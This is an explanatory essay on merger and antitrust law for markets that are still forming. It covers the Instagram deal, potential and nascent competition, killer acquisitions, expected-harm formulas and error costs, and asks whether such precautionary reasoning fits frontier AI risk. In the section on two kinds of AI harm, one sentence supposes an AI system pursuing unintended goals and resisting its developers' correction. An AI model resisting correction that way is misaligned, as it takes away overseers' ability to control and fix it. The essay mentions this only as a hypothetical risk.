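# Competition law for markets that are still forming, and whether its reasoning fits frontier AI risk

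## How merger law works and why new markets defeat it

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what firms may do to gain or keep power over a market. A firm with such power can raise prices, let quality slip or neglect research without losing enough customers to make doing so unprofitable. Most of the law deals with past conduct, such as a cartel fixing prices or a monopolist shutting out a rival. In merger control, which covers one company buying another, officials mostly have to predict a deal's effects, because they usually must decide before it closes.

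Officials can guess a merger's effects fairly well in an old industry. If two of the three cement makers in a region want to combine, officials know what cement is, who buys it, how far a lorry can carry it and what it cost last year. Their guesses are much worse when the product came out eighteen months ago and nobody has settled what it is for. Lawyers and economists have worked a good deal on that harder case, and their ideas are also relevant to artificial intelligence, where preventing severe harm may require acting before the evidence arrives.

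### The steps of an ordinary review

Reviewers begin by defining the relevant market, the set of products and places within which they will measure a firm's power. The standard method is to imagine that one firm owned everything in a candidate set, such as all the cement plants within 200 kilometres of a city, and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by about 5 per cent. If too many customers would switch to something outside the set, the set is too small, and the reviewers widen it and repeat the test.

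Reviewers next work out market shares, usually from revenue. They infer market power from these shares using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*. If the 20 per cent firm buys the 10 per cent firm, the index rises by 400 points. In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the two agencies that review US mergers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, presume harm when a deal adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. The presumption stands unless the companies rebut it.

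The companies usually try, and the review turns to the merger's likely effects. Reviewers ask whether the merged firm would raise prices, since a customer who gives up one of its brands may now switch to the other. They also ask whether the remaining firms would find it easier to follow one another's prices, and whether a newcomer would arrive soon enough to prevent these harms. Last, they weigh benefits such as lower costs, counting only those that the firms could not have achieved without merging and that customers would share in. Real reviews are looser than this, and an email in which an executive explains why he wants the rival gone can influence the outcome more than any concentration index.

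### The statutes

American merger law rests mainly on three provisions. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a purchase of shares or assets if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" (U.S. Code, *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*, 2024), or if it may push a market towards monopoly. Because of the words "may be", a challenger doesn't have to show that harm has happened or is certain to happen. Enforcers and companies have been arguing for decades over how likely it must be.

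Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits monopolising a market, or attempting or conspiring to do so, as the legal publisher Chambers explains in *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Size alone is not an offence. The government must show that a firm holds monopoly power and that it got or kept that power by excluding rivals, which ties section 2 to monopolies that already exist. In *Potential and Nascent Competition Mergers* (2025), Dale Collins, who teaches merger law at Georgetown, describes commentators who would extend section 2 by treating a monopolist's purchase of a small but threatening firm as itself the act of exclusion.

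The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 also requires the parties to a large enough deal to notify both agencies and then wait, normally 30 days, before closing. The main notification threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, up from $126.4 million the year before (Bracewell, *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*, 2026). Smaller deals need not be reported but can still be challenged, since section 7 has no minimum size. The required contents of the notification are unsettled. In early 2026, a federal judge in Texas struck down the agencies' replacement for their half-century-old form. The agencies are asking for comments on another attempt (Koenig, *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*, 2026).

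In the European Union, the Commission must block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition, in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position.

### A photo-sharing app with no revenue

In April 2012 Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app with tens of millions of users and no revenue, for $1 billion in cash and shares. The FTC and Britain's Office of Fair Trading both allowed the deal that August. By then, according to ITPro's *Facebook-Instagram merger gets US FTC approval*, the fall in Facebook's share price had cut the deal's value to about $747 million.

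The thought experiment for finding the market involves raising a price, and Instagram was free. Reviewers can ask instead whether users would put up with a slightly worse product, but nobody has a good way to measure a 5 per cent drop in quality. The British officials looked at online display advertising and photo apps, and at whether Facebook could shut out competing networks and apps, as The Drum reported in *Office of Fair Trading rules not to refer Facebook's $1bn acquisition* (2012). Those were reasonable places to look in 2012. When the FTC later sued to undo the purchase, it alleged a different market, "personal social networking", which contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a minor app called MeWe. By the time Judge James Boasberg ruled, in the U.S. District Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he thought that social networking and social media were no longer separate.

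Market shares are a problem too. Measured by revenue, Instagram's share of any market in 2012 was zero, so 2*ab* was also zero and the deal could not have raised the index, whatever share Facebook had. Reviewers can measure share in other ways, and the law firm Steptoe suggests in *Musings on Meta* that the time users spend in an app may be a useful measure where people use several apps at once. That would give Instagram a share above zero, but it would still measure how popular the app was at the time, whereas the worry was where it might be in five years.

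Inferring market power from shares also assumes that the list of rivals will stay the same for a while, which it did not in social media. The law firm Dechert notes in *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025) that the court called TikTok Meta's "fiercest rival" in 2025 but did not mention it in its 2021 and 2022 opinions.

Predicting a merger's effects means comparing the world after the deal with a world in which the deal never happened. The economist Yun (2020) writes in *Are We Dropping the Crystal Ball?* that judgments about rivals at this stage are ultimately about "what if". If Facebook had not bought Instagram in 2012, Instagram might have become a second Facebook, sold itself to another large company, or faded like most photo apps. The evidence available at the time could not rule out any of these outcomes.

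Weighing a merger's benefits may be the most awkward step. Instagram grew enormously after Facebook bought it. Facebook can credit its own engineers and advertising business and count that growth as a benefit of the merger, but a critic can take it as a sign of how strong a rival the public lost. Settling the question would require knowing how Instagram would have grown on its own, which nobody can observe.

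Waiting can give officials better evidence about a merger. C. Scott Hemphill and Tim Wu, law professors at New York University and Columbia, argue for more enforcement after deals have closed. With time, they write in *Nascent Competitors* (2020), hidden documents come to light and officials learn how durable the buyer's power was and how strong the target might have been. They don't consider it unfair hindsight to use such information. But the market changes in the meantime. Boasberg assessed Meta's position as it stood in 2025, and Dechert considers that choice pivotal to the FTC's defeat. An authority has no settled market to point to if it acts early, and may find that a different market has formed if it waits.

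### Four ideas that writers often blur

The law has terms for rivals that have not yet entered a market. People use these terms loosely, but the differences between them affect how much an enforcer has to prove.

Actual potential competition is the rivalry that an outside firm would bring by entering the market on its own. If that firm merges with one already inside, that entry never happens. Enforcers ask whether independent entry was reasonably probable and whether it would have made the market noticeably less concentrated or otherwise more competitive. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 4*, the part of the 2023 guidelines on potential entrants, the more concentrated the market, the lower the probability of entry that concerns the agencies. According to Collins, anyone challenging a merger on this ground must show that the market is already working badly, because otherwise a newcomer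 would improve nothing, and that the outsider has both the means and the motive to enter. The outsider must also be close to unique, and lawyers generally expect the agencies to leave a deal alone if three or more other firms could enter as easily. Courts want entry in the "near future", which lawyers take to mean about two years, or longer for drugs that still have to go through clinical trials.

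Merging companies often defend themselves by saying that a newcomer will soon restore competition. The agencies generally require a higher likelihood of entry to accept that defense than they do when they rely on possible entry to condemn a merger. They justify the difference by their duty to stop threats to competition in their incipiency, that is, while the threats are still forming.

Under the theory of perceived potential competition, firms in a market keep their prices low because they fear that a capable outsider would otherwise enter. The outsider may never do so, but if one of the firms buys it, they no longer have that reason to hold prices down and can raise them straight away. This harms current customers in an existing market, so an enforcer can in principle look for evidence of it in the record. The Supreme Court has accepted the theory, but has left open whether the loss of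 actual potential competition is enough for a violation. Even so, the agencies have hardly used the perceived version since 1980, which Collins thinks is because few situations fit it.

A nascent competitor is a firm whose unproven innovation could become a serious threat to an established one. Hemphill and Wu's leading example is Netscape, the maker of an early web browser. In the 1990s the browser could not replace Microsoft's Windows operating system, but Microsoft feared that it would grow into a substitute together with the programming language Java, and acted on that fear. Another example is PacBio, whose method of reading DNA in long stretches was more expensive per genome than Illumina's but was getting cheaper. Illumina, which had 80 per cent or more of the market, tried to buy it. The theory sets no two-year limit on when the threat must appear. For that reason, Collins regards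 it as a substantial extension of actual potential competition, and says nascent competitors almost always fail the older test. Hemphill and Wu would reply that the older test is the problem, since it lets a monopolist remove a threat if it moves early enough.

*Economic Issues in Assessing Potential and Nascent Competition* (2022), by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, sorts firms by whether they have entered the market. It treats a potential competitor as still outside the market and a nascent one as already inside, with a product that may constrain the incumbent later. Hemphill and Wu look instead at how unproven the innovation is. Netscape is a nascent competitor on their definition, but it is hard to see how it could be one on Cornerstone Research's, since it did not compete with Windows. Hemphill and Wu's definition is more useful for markets that are still forming, because it does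 not require anyone to know where the market's boundaries are.

A killer acquisition is a purchase made to stop the target's project and so prevent future competition. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) introduced the idea with a case from the drug industry. Questcor had a monopoly in the United States on a type of hormone drug that doctors use for infantile spasms and other serious conditions. In 2013 it bought the American development rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and then did not develop it. Questcor did not need to buy the company behind the drug, so the case is relevant to deals that take unusual forms. In December 2026 the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which apply from January 2027. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) describes them as the Commission's first guidance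 on killer acquisitions.

The other three terms describe the target's relation to the market, while "killer acquisition" describes what the buyer means to do with the target. The purchase of a nascent competitor may therefore be a killer acquisition or not. In Instagram's case, an enforcer alleging lost actual potential competition would have had to show that Instagram was about to enter Facebook's market by itself. To allege lost perceived potential competition, the enforcer would have needed signs that Facebook was treating its users better out of fear of Instagram. The nascent theory requires only that a fast-growing photo network might in time become a full rival, and *Disruptive Incumbents* (Hemphill, 2019) uses Instagram as its example of this. But Facebook kept Instagram running and built it up, so the purchase was not a killer acquisition, even if it was objectionable on other grounds.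 The label is often wrong when people apply it to every purchase of a start-up by a large technology company.

### Two kinds of uncertain harm from AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that meet this definition keep changing, and so do the products that companies build on them. Officials have noticed that this resembles earlier unsettled markets. In January 2026 Michael Franchak, a lawyer at the FTC, said that the 2023 merger guidelines were helping the agency with AI mergers because the field is so volatile, as Brown (2026) reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*.

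One harm officials might fear from such a deal is a loss of competition in AI markets. If a large company absorbs a start-up that would have offered a rival model, customers could face higher prices, fewer choices or slower improvement. Nobody can be sure of this in advance, for the same reasons that made the Instagram deal hard to judge. But this is a familiar kind of harm that reaches people through a market, and Congress wrote section 7 to prevent it.

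No step of a merger review considers catastrophic AI risk, which is the possibility of very large harm from misuse of advanced AI or from loss of control over it. Someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon, or a system might pursue goals its developers never intended and resist their attempts to correct it. The victims might not be anyone's customers. This harm could arise as easily in a market with a hundred competing developers and a very low concentration index as in a monopoly, perhaps more easily.

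The two harms raise different questions, though they are easy to confuse because the same few companies figure in both and each involves acting on a forecast. The first question is whether the methods competition authorities have developed for unformed markets work well for AI. The reasoning behind those methods allows officials to act against a serious but unproven threat because proof might come too late. The second question, which a yes to the first would not settle, is whether the same reasoning justifies intervening against catastrophic AI risk before any catastrophe has happened.

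## Expected harm and the cost of mistaken intervention

Most start-ups never become serious rivals to anyone, so an official reviewing the purchase of one can nearly always conclude that it probably wouldn't have either. Officials who stop there treat a small chance of a very large loss as no loss at all, which Hemphill (2020), in *Uncertain Harms*, calls a blind spot in the economics of antitrust. In his example, consumers face a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 billion. The expected harm, or the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is $200 million, and he thinks enforcers should obviously avoid such a loss if they can. Enforcers mostly haven't tried. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp and Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze drew very little scrutiny, which *Startup Acquisitions, Error Costs, and Antitrust Policy* attributes to uncertainty about what a start-up will become.

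### Two deals and one formula

Hemphill and Wu want officials reviewing a purchase to begin with the rival that the public might lose. Let *p* be the probability that the target company would have become a serious competitor if left alone, and let *H* be what customers would then have gained, such as lower prices and better products. The expected harm from the purchase is *p* × *H*. Officials should block the deal when *p* × *H* is larger than *B*, the benefits that only this buyer could bring.

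The restriction on *B* excludes many benefits. Suppose a start-up needs servers and a sales force. If any of a dozen companies could supply them, the incumbent's offer to do so adds nothing to *B*, because the start-up could get the same help from a buyer it doesn't threaten. Hemphill would allow a deal whose unique benefits are large enough, but he wants proof that the company with the most to fear from a start-up is also the one best able to help it.

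Here are two invented deals. In Deal A, a near-monopolist buys a start-up that will probably fail but would transform the market if it succeeded. In Deal B, a company buys a start-up that will probably succeed in a small way.

| | Deal A | Deal B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Harm if a successful rival is lost, *H* | $1,000m | $100m |
| Expected harm, *p* × *H* | $200m | $60m |
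| Benefits only this buyer brings, *B* | $50m | $80m |
| Better decision | Block | Allow |
| Decision under a more-likely-than-not rule | Allow | Block |
| Expected cost of following that rule | $150m | $20m |

Officials who follow a more-likely-than-not rule look only at *p*. They clear Deal A because 0.2 is less than one half and block Deal B because 0.6 is more, and both decisions are wrong. Dividing each side of the formula by *H* shows that blocking is justified only when *p* exceeds *B*/*H*, which is 5 per cent for Deal A and 80 per cent for Deal B. One half is the right threshold only when a deal's benefits are half as large as the harm it risks, and there is no reason to expect that.

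Nobody will know these figures to the nearest million, and Hemphill doesn't ask for an exact calculation. He thinks it is clear that the expected harm from the Instagram purchase may have been very large even if Instagram had only a modest chance of becoming a full rival. His confidence is reasonable for deals like A, where blocking is right unless *p* is below 0.05, a quarter of the estimate. It is much less reasonable for deals like B, where small errors change the answer. If another buyer could have supplied $30 million of the $80 million in benefits, only $50 million counts and officials should block the deal after all.

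Current legal tests resemble the more-likely-than-not rule. American law on actual potential competition requires that the target would probably have entered, and British officials apply a "balance of probabilities". Hemphill grants that these tests may let through few harmful deals, but he expects those few to be large. He and Wu would instead ban conduct that is reasonably capable of contributing significantly to an incumbent's hold on its market. Anyone challenging the conduct would not have to show that the target would probably have succeeded. Hemphill and Wu see uncertainty as a reason for caution but still favour "a bias to action", because they think the innovation at stake is so valuable.

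### Why incumbents buy early

A fixed probability test also gives incumbents a reason to buy early. Suppose the start-up in Deal A has a 20 per cent chance of success this year, rising to 40 per cent next year and 60 per cent the year after if it does well. An incumbent can safely buy in the first year, when the start-up is also cheaper, but will lose in court if it waits until the third. Hemphill and Wu call this a perverse incentive to accelerate anticompetitive plans. Under the formula, the incumbent gains no legal advantage by buying early, because the expected harm in Deal A exceeds the benefits in all three years.

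It might seem that an incumbent wouldn't bother to buy a start-up with a 20 per cent chance, let alone a 2 per cent one. The economist Richard Gilbert and the lawyer Douglas Melamed show why it might. In Gilbert and Melamed (2024), *Potential Competition and the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, the incumbent earns a profit of *M* while it has the market to itself. If the start-up enters, the incumbent earns only *I* and the start-up earns *E*. The start-up enters with probability *p*, so its owners will sell for their expected profit, *pE*. Buying therefore leaves the incumbent with *M* − *pE*. Doing nothing leaves it with (1 − *p*)*M* + *pI* on average. Buying is better when

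*M* − *pE* > (1 − *p*)*M* + *pI*.

Subtracting (1 − *p*)*M* from both sides and dividing by *p* leaves *M* > *I* + *E*, which does not depend on *p*. The purchase is profitable whenever one monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together, which is normally the case because competition lowers prices and reduces total profit.

Suppose *M* is $100 million, *I* is $50 million and *E* is $30 million. If the start-up has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, its owners will sell for $3 million, and the incumbent avoids an expected loss of $5 million. If the chance is 1 per cent, they will sell for $300,000, and the incumbent avoids an expected loss of $500,000. The incumbent's gain from the purchase shrinks as the chance falls, but it never becomes a loss. The incumbent therefore has reason to buy start-ups that are unlikely to succeed, and a court that ignores such start-ups will miss most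 of its acquisitions. NYU Law's *Eating to Win*, an account of Hemphill and Wu's article, explains that they expect larger monopolies to go after even the smallest threats because they have more to protect.

Gilbert and Melamed argue that the consumer harm shrinks as *p* falls, while some of the deal's benefits may not, so many purchases of long-shot firms will be harmless on balance. They add that an optimistic founder may refuse to sell for what an outsider thinks the firm is worth.

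### What the buyer reveals

Officials have no good way to estimate *p* for a company with no revenue. The incumbent buying it may have one, since it knows the business and has money at stake. Hemphill and Wu therefore put a lot of weight on evidence of the buyer's intent, which they say in effect lets officials use the buyer's expertise.

Internal documents are the most vivid evidence. In November 2020 the US Department of Justice sued to block Visa's $5.3 billion purchase of Plaid, a financial technology firm that was developing an online payment platform. A Visa vice president had written, "I don't want to be IBM to their Microsoft", and had drawn Plaid as an island volcano with only a small part of the mountain visible. The companies abandoned the deal two months later. NYU Law treats the documents as damning, but the case never reached a judgment, so we don't know how much weight a court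 would have given them.

A price that makes sense only if the buyer expects to gain from weaker competition can also count as evidence, as can a habit of buying young rivals. The argument from price has a precedent in drug patent disputes. A company with a patented drug sues a maker of cheap copies, called generics, and the generic maker replies that the patent is invalid or doesn't cover its version. If the generic maker wins, it enters the market early and prices fall. Sometimes the patent holder instead pays the generic maker millions of dollars to drop the fight and stay out of the market until the patent expires. Hemphill supposes that early entry would be worth $1 billion to consumers and that the generic maker had a 20 per cent chance of winning. The settlement then costs consumers $200 million in expected benefits, even though the patent holder would probably have won.

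The drug companies argued that the courts should ignore improbable harms of this kind. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2013, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis*. It didn't ban the payments outright, but held that judges should assess them under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the justifications, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Patent-Antitrust* explains. The Court also said that judges could avoid retrying the patent case by looking at the size of the payment, because a company with a strong patent has little reason to pay a challenger a large sum. *Actavis and Error Costs*, by Edlin, Hemphill, Hovenkamp and colleagues, proposes a rule for doing this. The plaintiff meets its initial burden by showing that the payment exceeds the legal costs the patent holder saved by settling, and that the generic maker accepted limits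 on competing. For example, if a company saves $10 million in legal costs and pays $150 million, the other $140 million was paid for something else.

The drug cases support the principle, but merger officials should be more careful about the method. In a patent dispute, the product exists and doctors already prescribe it, so officials can make a fair estimate of *H*. Only *p* is in doubt, and a trial would have settled whether the generic maker could enter. With a start-up, officials are guessing at both. An overpayment is also harder to interpret, because the buyer may have good plans for the product or its chief executive may have been too enthusiastic.

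Documents are also imperfect evidence because most deals have mixed motives, as Jonathan Jacobson and Christopher Mufarrige, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, point out in Jacobson and Mufarrige (2020), *Acquisitions of "Nascent" Competitors*. They accept intent as decisive only in the rare cases where the sole purpose was either to quash a threat or to improve a product. In Gilbert and Melamed's algebra, *p* drops out, so an incumbent's eagerness to buy shows that it has profits to protect, but not that the start-up was likely to succeed. An email about a "threat" therefore helps officials estimate *H* more than *p*.

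### Requiring less probability when more is at stake

Since the threshold *B*/*H* falls as *H* rises, officials need less probability as the possible harm grows. The economists Giulio Federico, Fiona Scott Morton and Carl Shapiro proposed a version of this sliding scale in 2020 for cases where nobody can tell whether the target would have taken business from the incumbent in the foreseeable future. They would require less likelihood when the buyer has more market power. Market power is a practical substitute for *H* because customers of a firm with 90 per cent of a market have more to gain from a challenger than customers who already choose among four suppliers, and because officials can observe an incumbent's position today but not a start-up's future.

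Jacobson and Mufarrige say the scale makes good sense, although they suspect the three economists would intervene more often than they themselves would. Their support is notable because their firm represented Google, Twitter and many Silicon Valley start-ups, as well as PacBio when Illumina tried to buy it. They also think the Supreme Court's old requirements for potential competition cases are too strict and would let many harmful deals through, especially in technology.

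Their proposed test keeps the same probability threshold for all but the most extreme harms, whereas the economists would lower it gradually as the potential harm grows. The buyer must be truly dominant, and the target must be likely to capture at least 10 per cent of the buyer's market, normally within two or three years. The probability of harm must be above 50 per cent, unless the harm would be so severe that nobody could risk it. Their example of such severity is COVID-19 or something less deadly but still really serious, which is closer to what people fear from advanced AI than to the harms in ordinary merger cases. They expect the exception to apply rarely. Deal A would almost certainly go through, because a billion dollars in lost savings would not qualify for the exception. The two-to-three-year limit also brings back the incentive to buy early, since an incumbent that sees a threat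 five years away can buy the target now.

### Two more terms in the formula

Critics of a bias to action mostly accept the arithmetic but think it leaves out costs. Their main tool is the error-cost framework, under which lawmakers choose the rules that minimise the combined cost of intervening against harmless conduct (false positives), failing to intervene against harmful conduct (false negatives) and running the system. The economists Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick applied this reasoning in 1979 to predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out rivals, and concluded that no single rule would suit every market. Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who soon became a federal appeals judge, extended it to all of antitrust in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984).

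On a simple reading, the framework favors neither intervention nor restraint. Easterbrook tilted it toward restraint by arguing that mistaken intervention does longer-lasting harm. If a court wrongly lets a monopolist keep its power, the monopolist's high prices attract newcomers and the market eventually repairs the damage, whereas wrongly condemning a useful practice sets a precedent that stops every other firm from using it and that competitors cannot undo. *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, by the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, argues that this matters more in young industries, because judges are more likely to misread a business practice they have never seen before, and a mistaken ban then discourages others from trying anything new.

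Both points fit into the two-deal example. Suppose that the $1,000 million of harm in Deal A consists of $100 million a year for ten years. If another company would have broken the monopoly after two years, *H* is only $200 million, the expected harm is $40 million and officials should allow the deal. They should block it only if the monopoly would last more than two and a half years. The formula also needs a term for deals that never happen because other companies saw this one blocked. Blocking Deal A gains $150 million on average, but if the ban deters harmless deals worth more than that in total, the public is worse off. Hemphill and Wu can therefore agree with Easterbrook on how to do the sum and still reach the opposite answer, because they disagree about two facts, how long a wrongly permitted monopoly lasts and how much useful activity a ban discourages.

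Aurelien Portuese of George Washington University calls recent American and European policy "precautionary antitrust", a term that obscures how much the two sides share. He sees in this policy the precautionary principle, which in European law lets authorities act against potential risks to health, safety and the environment and put those interests above economic ones. *Precautionary Antitrust* (Portuese, 2022) argues that this approach is hostile to innovation, because large firms need some market power to earn the profits that pay for research. His description fits the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which bans certain conduct by large platforms in advance and reverses the burden of proof. It doesn't fit the formula, which counts economic benefits in full and allows Deal B despite a 60 per cent chance of harm.

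Manne's deeper objection is that the inputs are missing. He distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes. He thinks courts usually know neither the outcomes nor the probabilities when a business practice is new. An official can reply that for Deal A they only need to judge whether *p* is above 5 per cent, without estimating it. That works if *H* and *B* are roughly right, but the official has had to guess at those too.

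### How quickly markets repair themselves

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, applies the error-cost case to generative AI in *The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024). He describes regulators who assume that digital markets always end in monopoly and therefore want to act before one forms. He finds that capable newcomers can generally get what they need, including money, chips, cloud computing, data and existing models, and that many have entered the market. He considers big technology companies' investments in AI developers an efficient way to combine the companies' money and computers with the developers' skill. If regulators presume that such arrangements are harmful and require the companies to prove otherwise, they may suppress useful practices before anyone has the evidence to assess them.

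Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares antitrust regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they haven't yet committed. He lists the regulators' actions since ChatGPT appeared. In January 2024 the FTC ordered companies to hand over information about their AI investments and partnerships. British and European officials examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In its Google search case, the Department of Justice asked a court to bar Google from investing in AI developers, then asked instead for advance notice of every such investment. At the end of 2025 none of the investigations into partnerships had gone beyond an early stage, though some may still have been open. Up to then, the harm from the false positives that worried him was mainly the cost of answering regulators' questions,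 along with any deals companies didn't attempt.

Barnett's history of fallen leaders is the best evidence that markets correct themselves quickly. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, before its value collapsed in the crash. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android arrived. Among American teenagers, the share using Facebook fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022. But over the same years, according to a survey that Barnett cites, the share using Instagram rose from 52 to 62 per cent. Both products belonged to the same company, so many of the teenagers who left Facebook stayed with its owner. The example supports Hemphill and Wu at least as much as it supports Barnett.

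Barnett's survey of the AI industry in August 2025 has similar difficulties. It lists eight independent developers of general-purpose models and six large platforms with their own models, and he notes that no company is the only source of any component. He infers how concentrated each part of the industry is from the number of companies he lists, which he calls anecdotal evidence, but that number can't show whether one firm has 80 per cent of sales. Investors had put an estimated $98.7 billion into independent model developers. Barnett takes the money flowing into start-ups as a sign that capital is no barrier to entry, but it might also show how much money a new competitor would need.

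Later developments do support his picture of rivalry. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a post on Truth on the Market, describes OpenAI as the most visible leader in consumer AI and gives Anthropic an edge in sales to businesses, ahead of the large technology companies that regulators feared. The post also warns that if officials threaten to intervene whenever those companies form alliances with start-ups, they may protect today's leading AI firms from their best-funded challengers. The formula should include that cost. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic are strong evidence of competition partly because no incumbent has bought them. If Google had acquired OpenAI in its early years, nobody could now cite ChatGPT as a threat to Google's search engine.

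Opinions differ on whether the established firms can still use their position to gain an advantage. Alex Slawson warns in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* that companies with monopolies in chips, cloud computing or operating systems may use them to take over AI services by cutting rivals off from supplies or customers. Barnett answers that most developers work with several platforms at once, so no single platform can shut them out. The same dispute exists over data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) argues that developers have found ways to train models with less data, and that existing law could deal with a firm that hoarded data if one ever did.

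Andrew Gavil, a law professor at Howard University, and Steven Salop, an economist at Georgetown, make the most direct attack on Easterbrook's assumption that markets correct themselves. In *Probability, Presumptions and Evidentiary Burdens in Antitrust Analysis* (2020), they argue that the assumption was mistaken and that later economics has made it obsolete. They see a particular danger of wrongly excusing firms in markets with economies of scale, where bigger firms have lower costs, and network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people join. High prices may not attract newcomers to such a market, since a newcomer starts with higher costs and few users. Their article concerns conduct that shuts rivals out, not mergers. But the argument is even stronger when an incumbent buys start-ups, because it is buying the newcomers that would otherwise correct the market.

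### Whether start-ups would lose their funding

Many investors back young companies in the hope of selling them to a large one. Jacobson and Mufarrige argue that investors will put less money into start-ups if officials block these sales. They cite a study by Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov, who found that countries had more venture capital deals after making takeovers easier, and that American laws that made takeovers harder reduced venture investment. *Deterrence in Merger Review*, a theoretical paper, models companies that must decide at each stage of a review whether to continue, without knowing what the agency or court will do. In the model, recent American policy changes discourage more good mergers than bad ones.

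Neither result settles the matter. General takeover laws affect every company and every buyer, so Phillips and Zhdanov measured something much broader than a rule against purchases by the most threatened incumbent. The value of the lost deals also matters more than their number. Stopping Deal A is worth $150 million and losing Deal B costs $20 million, so officials would still produce a net gain if they lost seven deals like B for each one like A that they prevented.

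Hemphill replies that his rule would not affect most sales. It would bar one buyer, or at most a couple, and a promising start-up is likely to have other interested buyers. Hemphill and Wu accept that blocking too many purchases would be undesirable, and they would not restrict any buyer that the start-up doesn't threaten.

Their answer is good but slightly understates the possible loss to investors, because the barred buyer is often the one that would have paid the most. In the example using Gilbert and Melamed's algebra, the start-up was worth $3 million to its owners and up to $5 million to the incumbent. If other buyers would also pay $3 million, investors could lose as much as 40 per cent of the sale price. Whether that would discourage them depends on how often they sell to a threatened monopolist. If one of twenty equally priced sales brought in 40 per cent less, their total would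 fall by 2 per cent. The loss would be far greater in an industry where a single company buys nearly every promising start-up. The extra $2 million also comes out of the profit that the incumbent keeps by avoiding competition, and it is hard to see why the public should want that money to encourage investment.

### Who has to prove what

Both *p* and *H* describe the world without the deal, which no one can observe, and Yun argues that speculation about it should not push policy towards either leniency or aggression. He would have agencies use observable evidence to judge whether the target is different enough from the remaining competitors to deserve a closer look. He also turns to studies of past mergers to ask whether there is a problem to solve.

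Jacobson and Mufarrige do the same with a list of famous purchases. Instagram passed a billion users under Facebook. YouTube grew from 100 million video views a day around the time Google bought it to more than five billion. They say critics have not identified any purchase that deprived consumers of meaningful competition, and they call the claim that users would have been even better off without these deals speculative at best.

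But Jacobson and Mufarrige's claim that the deals helped is itself speculation about what would have happened without them. A list of the best-known purchases is also a poor sample for finding harm, because products that a buyer shuts down don't become famous. They accept that a strategy of buying companies one after another to remove any threat could justify a different outcome, and they mention reports that Facebook had such a strategy.

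Yun is right that the evidence will usually be missing, but officials still have to allow the deal or block it, and allowing it also assumes something about what would have happened without it. When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses, so who bears the burden matters more than any estimate of *p*. A committee on digital platforms at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center proposed that courts presume a merger unlawful when a dominant firm buys a "uniquely likely" future competitor, unless the firm shows otherwise. Jacobson and Mufarrige reject the idea, partly because inventions can come out of a teenager's garage and nobody can say who is uniquely likely to produce one. They agree that the merging companies should have to prove the benefits of a deal, *B*, since those companies have the best information about them. Hemphill and Wu's side wants that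 too, so the disagreement between the two camps is about *p* × *H*.

Gavil and Salop point out that antitrust courts have relied on presumptions for more than a century. Courts condemn price-fixing without examining its effects because it is so likely to do harm. They also infer harm when a firm with a large market share engages in a type of conduct that tends to exclude rivals. Gavil and Salop argue that from the 1970s judges came to expect more and more economic evidence from plaintiffs, and that fear of false positives had turned a neutral starting point into a presumption in the defendant's favour. They would reverse this by lightening the plaintiff's burden where the defendant has substantial market power.

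If that approach were applied to the purchase of a start-up, the government would have to establish the incumbent's power and signs that the incumbent saw the start-up as a threat, both of which it can realistically show. The incumbent would then have to prove benefits that outweigh the risk. How often such a rule would catch harmless deals depends on what incumbents normally do with the rivals they buy. Outsiders can't find this out in most industries, but in the drug industry researchers can follow a project after its owner changes and see whether work on it continued.

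## What the research on killer acquisitions found

Most drug projects fail, so a company that buys one and drops it may have had good reasons. To separate those cases from killer acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues worked out which projects a buyer would drop to protect its own product, then checked whether those projects were dropped more often than others.

### Why a buyer would abandon a promising drug

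In the model, a small company owns a half-developed drug, and an incumbent already sells a treatment for the same condition. The incumbent can buy the small company. Whoever then owns the project decides whether to pay for the remaining development, which may fail.

In an invented example, an incumbent earns $100 million from its drug while a small company develops a competing one. If the small company succeeds, it will earn $60 million and the incumbent's profit will fall to $50 million. If the incumbent owned both drugs, they would earn $130 million together. Success is therefore worth $60 million to the small company but only $30 million to the incumbent, because much of the new drug's profit would replace profit from the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962.

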